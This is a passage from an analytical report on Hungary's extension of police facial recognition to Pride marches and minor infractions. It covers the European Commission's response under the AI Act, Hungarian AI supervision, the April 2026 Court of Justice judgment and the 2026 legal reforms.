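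National courts could rule only if someone brought a case, such as a marcher challenging a fine. The marcher could have argued that the police had obtained the evidence illegally, and the judge could have asked the Court of Justice what Article 5 meant, but there were no fines to challenge after Budapest Pride. The Kúria's cases concerned bans on assemblies, and it refused all three requests to refer questions to the Court of Justice. On 31 May it called the matter internal, on 11 June it found a reference unnecessary because the organisers had won, and on 20 June it said there was not enough time.

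The Commission begins an infringement procedure by sending the government a letter of formal notice asking it to respond. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion setting out the alleged breach and a deadline for ending it. Only then can the Commission take the case to the Court of Justice, where it can also ask for interim measures, which may suspend a national law until judgment.

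### From Pécs to late 2026

The organisations tried again before the Pécs march. Dénes wrote to McGrath for Liberties on 29 September, and ECNL, EDRi and the HCLU co-signed the letter (Dénes 2025, *Civil Society Calls on Commission to Act*). They asked the Commission to open an infringement procedure over Article 5 and the Charter and to speed it up, and they asked for interim measures if the case went ahead.

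Their letter had a stronger factual basis than the June letter in one respect. Pécs Pride was plainly an assembly, unlike Budapest's municipal event, so the signatories called it the first event to fall fully within the new laws. They still had no evidence that facial recognition had been used. They wrote that Hungary was "preparing to deploy" near real-time technology, but identified no order, equipment or police plan that showed this.

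On 2 October, two days before the march, the Commission said it was still "studying" the law and had not opened an infringement procedure, according to the campaign site reclaiming.eu (2025). Two weeks later, Karolina Iwańska of ECNL accused the EU of signalling through its "silence" that governments could ignore essential safeguards (EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, 2025). None of the organisations reported a substantive reply to either letter. The Commission's documented answers to members of the European Parliament are McGrath's speeches in the April and June debates. No written answer on facial recognition at Pride is known.

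There is no record of an infringement procedure over facial recognition by early December 2026. The Commission won its older case in April 2026, when the Court of Justice ruled against the 2021 law, but that judgment did not repeal the 2025 provisions. In June, section 13/A and the power to use automatic comparison for any infraction were still in force, and six Hungarian organisations asked the new government and parliament to remove them (HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026)). On 13 October, parliament cut the anti-LGBTQI passages from the 2021 law, and Brussels welcomed the vote (Euronews' *Elfogadta a parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026)). By then, the Commission had not said publicly whether Hungary's facial recognition rules complied with Article 5, apart from its conditional answer in March 2025.

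### Whether waiting left marchers unprotected

Five LGBTI and rights organisations accused the Commission of "complicity" shortly before Budapest Pride. In ILGA-Europe's *Budapest Pride Could Have Been Legal and Safe* (2025), they argued that the Commission should have opened a new infringement procedure and asked the Court to suspend the law. They wrote that the march could have been lawful and safe if von der Leyen had spoken out three months earlier and taken legal action. They held the Commission responsible for any fine or arrest that followed.

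An ordinary infringement procedure could not have helped marchers within three months. The Commission opened its case against Hungary's 2021 law the same year parliament passed it, but the Court did not hold its hearing until November 2024 and gave judgment in April 2026. Faster help would have required an interim order, which the Court grants only if the case looks serious and the matter is urgent.

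The June letter suggested the quickest way to get an interim order, through the case already before the Court. Suspending the 2021 rule would have removed the content prohibition that section 13/A refers to, and with it the main ground for banning Pride. The Commission would have had to explain why suspending a rule almost four years old had become urgent, but it could have pointed to the new ban and the date of the march. The Court might still have refused. Even if granted, the order would have left the police free to use automatic comparison for jaywalking and every other infraction.

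The Commission never published a full defence of its restraint, but the best one available is that it lacked the facts. In an infringement case the Commission has to prove the breach and cannot rely on presumptions, and nobody could show that Hungarian police had searched for a marcher's face in real time, or even that they planned to. The lack of evidence was a good reason not to accuse Hungary of illegal use, but it did not justify failing to ask, because a letter of formal notice exists partly to obtain a government's explanation, and the Commission can request information before sending one. There is no public sign that it asked Hungary about facial recognition. It could also have made arguments that did not depend on police conduct, such as that section 12/A was not clear enough to satisfy the Charter.

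The Commission could also point to its pending case against Hungary's 2021 law. A judgment against that law would weaken the legal basis of the Pride ban, and in June 2025 the Court's Advocate General, Tamara Ćapeta, had just advised the judges to rule against Hungary. A second case on much the same ground might have added little. But the pending case began more than two years before Hungary extended facial recognition to all infractions, so it could not decide whether that extension was legal. The case explains the Commission's restraint over the assembly ban much better than its restraint over the AI Act.

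The critics' warning about fines did not come true in Budapest. The clearest harm fell on the organisers, who spent months under investigation or facing charges under assembly law, and enforcing Article 5 would not have spared them. But the Commission could have told ordinary marchers clearly what the police could lawfully do with their faces, and formally demanded that Hungary say what it intended. In June 2025 it could argue that it had had only three months to respond. By the Pécs march it had had six and the penalty rules were in force, but people deciding whether to attend still had only the Commission's conditional answer from March.

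## What the affair says about Hungary's AI governance

Hungary expanded police powers to use facial recognition seven months before it passed the law implementing the AI Act. When the government changed in 2026, the police stopped treating Budapest Pride as illegal, but the rules on facial recognition were slower to change.

### What Hungary had built

In 2018 the government founded the AI Coalition, an advisory forum of companies, universities and public bodies that has no authority over the police. In 2020 the government published a national AI strategy through 2030, which was mainly a plan for economic development. The rights groups' reform proposals of June 2026 mention no statement on the Pride law by the Coalition or any other official AI body, though the groups had no particular reason to record one.

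Parliament adopted the implementing law, Act LXXV of 2025, on 21 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 December, according to the *Hungary* entry in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The vote came 11 weeks after the EU deadline for appointing national AI authorities and 17 days after the Pécs march. The last two provisions, on the duties of the market surveillance authority, took effect on 2 August 2026.

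A week before that vote, Tordai (2025), an opposition member of parliament, proposed repealing the provisions of Act III, the Pride law, to restore freedom of assembly (*A gyermekek védelmével összefüggő, valamint az ehhez kapcsolódó törvények módosításáról szóló 2025*). The provisions were still in force the following summer.

Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires each country to have police biometric systems supervised by its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. In Hungary the obvious candidate is the National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, which already oversees police searches of face data under data protection law. For now, the supervisor can do little under the AI Act beyond enforcing the ban in Article 5, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

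Hungary created its data protection authority in 2012 to replace the data protection commissioner, whose term it ended early. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-288/12 that ending the term early breached the independence that EU law guarantees to such supervisors. The ruling is weak evidence of how the authority behaves today. A complaint that the HCLU made in 2025 is a more recent test.

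### The refused information requests

The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) filed information requests from March to July 2025 but could not obtain even the software's brand, accuracy, speed or capacity. The HCLU, Háttér Society and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee told the UN that some of the bodies the HCLU asked claimed not to be data controllers, the legal term for bodies that decide why and how personal data are used. If every body involved denies being the controller, marchers have nobody to ask whether the police searched for their faces.

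The missing capacity figure matters for Article 5 because capacity determines whether the police could identify a crowd during a march. If they had 1,000 usable pictures, a system that handles ten searches a minute would finish in 100 minutes, when many of the marchers would probably still be in the street. At one search a minute, it would take almost 17 hours, so most of the identifications would be retrospective.

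The police may have good reasons to keep some technical details secret, since knowing the exact software could help someone attack or evade it. That risk less clearly justifies withholding an accuracy rate.

The police said they kept no figures on wrongful identifications. The three organisations object that ministerial regulations require statistical monitoring of all infraction procedures. The police statement may still be true, because an authority can count cases without counting mistakes, but without those figures a supervisor has no error rate to check. The organisations also could not establish which police unit would handle the cases if a march crossed from one district into another.

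In July 2025 the HCLU complained to the data protection authority that the refusals violated the constitutional rights to access public information and to control one's own personal data. The organisations' account of the complaint, written four months later, mentions no decision. The authority was in an awkward position because it was also one of the bodies the HCLU had asked for information.

### Two readings of the affair

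On a pessimistic reading, a state that extends police facial recognition in this way cannot credibly supervise it. Parliament passed Act III in a day. The passage on facial analysis in the official reasoning, published in Magyar Közlöny, notes that the authorities may now use it to identify people suspected of infractions but does not explain why they need to. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, Hungary had held no public consultation even when it first introduced facial recognition. The authorities then refused to release the basic facts that outsiders would need to check the system.

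The affair is strong evidence about parliament, the ministries and the police, but weaker evidence about the supervisor, which did not write the law and does not run the system. A supervisor could be stricter than the government that appointed its head. The pessimistic reading would be much more convincing if the data protection authority had investigated the searches and excused them, or had refused to investigate, but neither is documented.

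On a more favourable reading, the civilian AI regime is a separate matter. Act III came from members of the governing parties, not from the officials responsible for AI policy. The AI Act also separates the supervision of police biometrics from most other AI supervision. A Hungarian company that wants to know whether its recruitment software complies with the AI Act has little reason to care how the police identify marchers. On this view, Hungary's AI authorities should be judged by how they treat such companies, though in 2025 they had almost no record of dealing with them.

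Oversight of commercial AI is separate from police use of facial recognition, but that does not excuse the state as a whole. Article 5 is part of the same regulation as the rules for companies, and it took effect earlier than most of them. A country that supervised recruitment software well but never examined its own police would have implemented only part of the Act. A favourable view of Hungary's AI governance is therefore reasonable for commercial AI, but a pessimistic view fits the evidence on police facial recognition better, at least under the government that passed Act III.

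### The election and the April 2026 judgment

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, ending Orbán's 16 years in power (Wahl, 2026, in *Hungary*, a chronology of rule of law developments). Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. With more than two-thirds of the seats, Tisza could amend the constitution as well as ordinary laws without opposition votes, so leaving the 2025 rules in place would be its own choice.

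Tisza had not promised to change them. Hegyi (2026), in *A tiltakozás alapjog!*, a paper for the HCLU on restoring freedom of assembly, found only very general commitments in the party's programme. Tisza pledged to listen to people's opinions and wrote that nobody should have to fear being disadvantaged for them.

Nine days after the election, the Court of Justice ruled in C-769/22, the Commission's case against the 2021 child protection law. Sitting as the Full Court, it found that the law breached EU rules on services, the GDPR and several Charter rights, including human dignity, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. It also found, for the first time, that a member state had breached Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the EU's founding values. Wahl reports that the Court limited such findings to "manifest and particularly serious breaches" of those values.

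Section 13/A depends on a prohibition that the 2021 law introduced in section 6/A of Hungary's child protection act. In its judgment, the Court found that prohibition contrary to EU law, which undermined section 13/A. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners concluded that Hungary had to repeal section 13/A to comply with the judgment. Hegyi wrote that the judgment had already left section 13/A without substance, but that it should still be removed from the statute book.

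The judgment had no comparable effect on the facial recognition rules, since even the GDPR breach arose from the 2021 law. Police kept the power to use automatic comparison against jaywalkers.

### A lawful march under the same law

In late May 2026 the Budapest police chief, Tamás Terdik, told the city assembly that the police had found no reason to ban the Pride march, which took place on 27 June. *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”* (Vatai, 2026), a report published on the morning of the march, points out that the law had not changed since the police banned the 2025 march.

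Vatai considers the change of government the obvious explanation. The April judgment is another possible explanation, since it gave the police a legal reason to stop applying section 13/A. Because the two events came so close together, the police decision alone cannot show which mattered more. In March, before either event, the police had still banned a demonstration for transgender visibility.

Magyar, by contrast, told RTL on 9 June that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules, and that the government was ready to amend the law if professional or civil society organisations thought it necessary (RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026)). His claim about 2025 is hard to reconcile with the Kúria's rulings, which, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, meant that any appearance of homosexuality or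 transgender identity at an assembly was enough to make it illegal. If he is right, though, the same wording allows one police chief to ban a march and another to accept it. The right to march would then depend on who is in charge, which suggests why amending the law was important. Hegyi told Vatai that section 13/A could still provide a legal basis for harassing marchers in future.

On 18 June, HVG reported, six civil society organisations sent reform proposals to Magyar, to the justice minister, to the minister leading the Prime Minister's Office and to members of three parliamentary committees. They asked parliament to repeal section 13/A, along with the infraction of attending an assembly it forbids and the special rules for collecting fines. They also proposed that parliament immediately return automatic facial comparison to its scope before Act III, and then hold a public consultation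 on which offences are serious enough to justify facial recognition at all.

### The October 2026 law

On 13 October parliament adopted a government bill on child protection by 139 votes to 51, with Fidesz, KDNP and the far-right party Mi Hazánk voting against (Euronews' *A parlament elfogadta az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026)). It removed the anti-LGBTQI passages from the 2021 law. According to Euronews, it also tightened rules on media content, restricted political and commercial advertising in public places and sped up decisions about infants left in hospitals.

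These published summaries do not mention the Assembly Act or facial recognition, so it is unclear whether the October vote repealed section 13/A or the extension of automatic comparison to all infractions. Both rules were in force when Budapest Pride took place in June. Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026), published a month before the vote, called the government's reforms an important step but said the job was not finished.

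The vote probably disabled the Pride ban even if section 13/A survived. Section 13/A forbids only what section 6/A of the child protection act prohibits, so removing that act's passages on homosexuality and gender change would leave the police without their main ground for banning Pride. Formally repealing section 13/A would still be clearer for organisers and police, and would prevent a later parliament from reviving the ban by restoring a few words in the child protection act.

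### Why the facial recognition rule can outlast the Pride ban

The extension of facial recognition has no such link to the 2021 law. Act III added it to the facial image act of 2015, which now lists the prevention and detection of infractions, without restriction, among the purposes of the register. Repealing section 13/A would not change those purposes. Section 56(5) of the infractions act contains a related power, as birosag.hu's *2025 aprilisban hatalyba lepo jogszabalyok* (2025) shows. The six organisations left section 56(5) off their list of provisions to repeal, so a parliament that followed the list exactly could leave the two acts inconsistent.

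Repealing the special infraction for Pride would still leave protesters exposed. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners noted that the repeal would not affect the general rule, which makes it an infraction to attend a banned assembly on any subject. Act III lets the police use facial recognition to enforce that rule too.

The police can also ban assemblies on other grounds, which Hegyi argues the 2018 Assembly Act defines too broadly. He adds that the Kúria lets them ban an assembly when a risk to public order is merely probable. He also reports that the police, with the Kúria's approval, had made it impossible to speak at demonstrations in support of antifascism or in solidarity with Palestinians. If parliament repealed only section 13/A, the police could still ban an antifascist march, photograph the people who attended and run their faces through facial recognition the next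 day.

Even a lawful march can lead to infractions. When demonstrators continue beyond the place or time notified to the police, the authorities may decide that assembly law no longer protects them and fine them for traffic offences. Hegyi writes that the police restrict such protests with cordons, mass identity checks and infraction procedures, in which they can also use facial recognition. Because the police often do not formally disperse the crowd, the organisers cannot challenge the restrictions through the special lawsuit for dispersals.

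The HCLU signed the joint proposals, but Hegyi's paper asks for a stricter limit at assemblies: police should use facial recognition only to identify people who commit violent acts. The two demands would have different effects:

| Person the police want to identify | Rule since April 2025 | Joint proposals, first step | Hegyi's limit for assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone peacefully attending a banned assembly | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
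| A marcher who commits a traffic infraction punishable only by a fine | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A peaceful demonstrator suspected of an infraction punishable by detention | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Someone who commits a violent crime at an assembly | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A jaywalker with no connection to an assembly | Allowed | Not allowed | Not covered |

The joint proposals would reverse Act III quickly, and for most peaceful marchers the result would be the same as under Hegyi's limit. But until the consultation led to further changes, the police could still use automatic comparison in identity checks, as the law has allowed since 2020. An officer could stop a marcher and compare their face with the register without suspecting them of attending a banned assembly.
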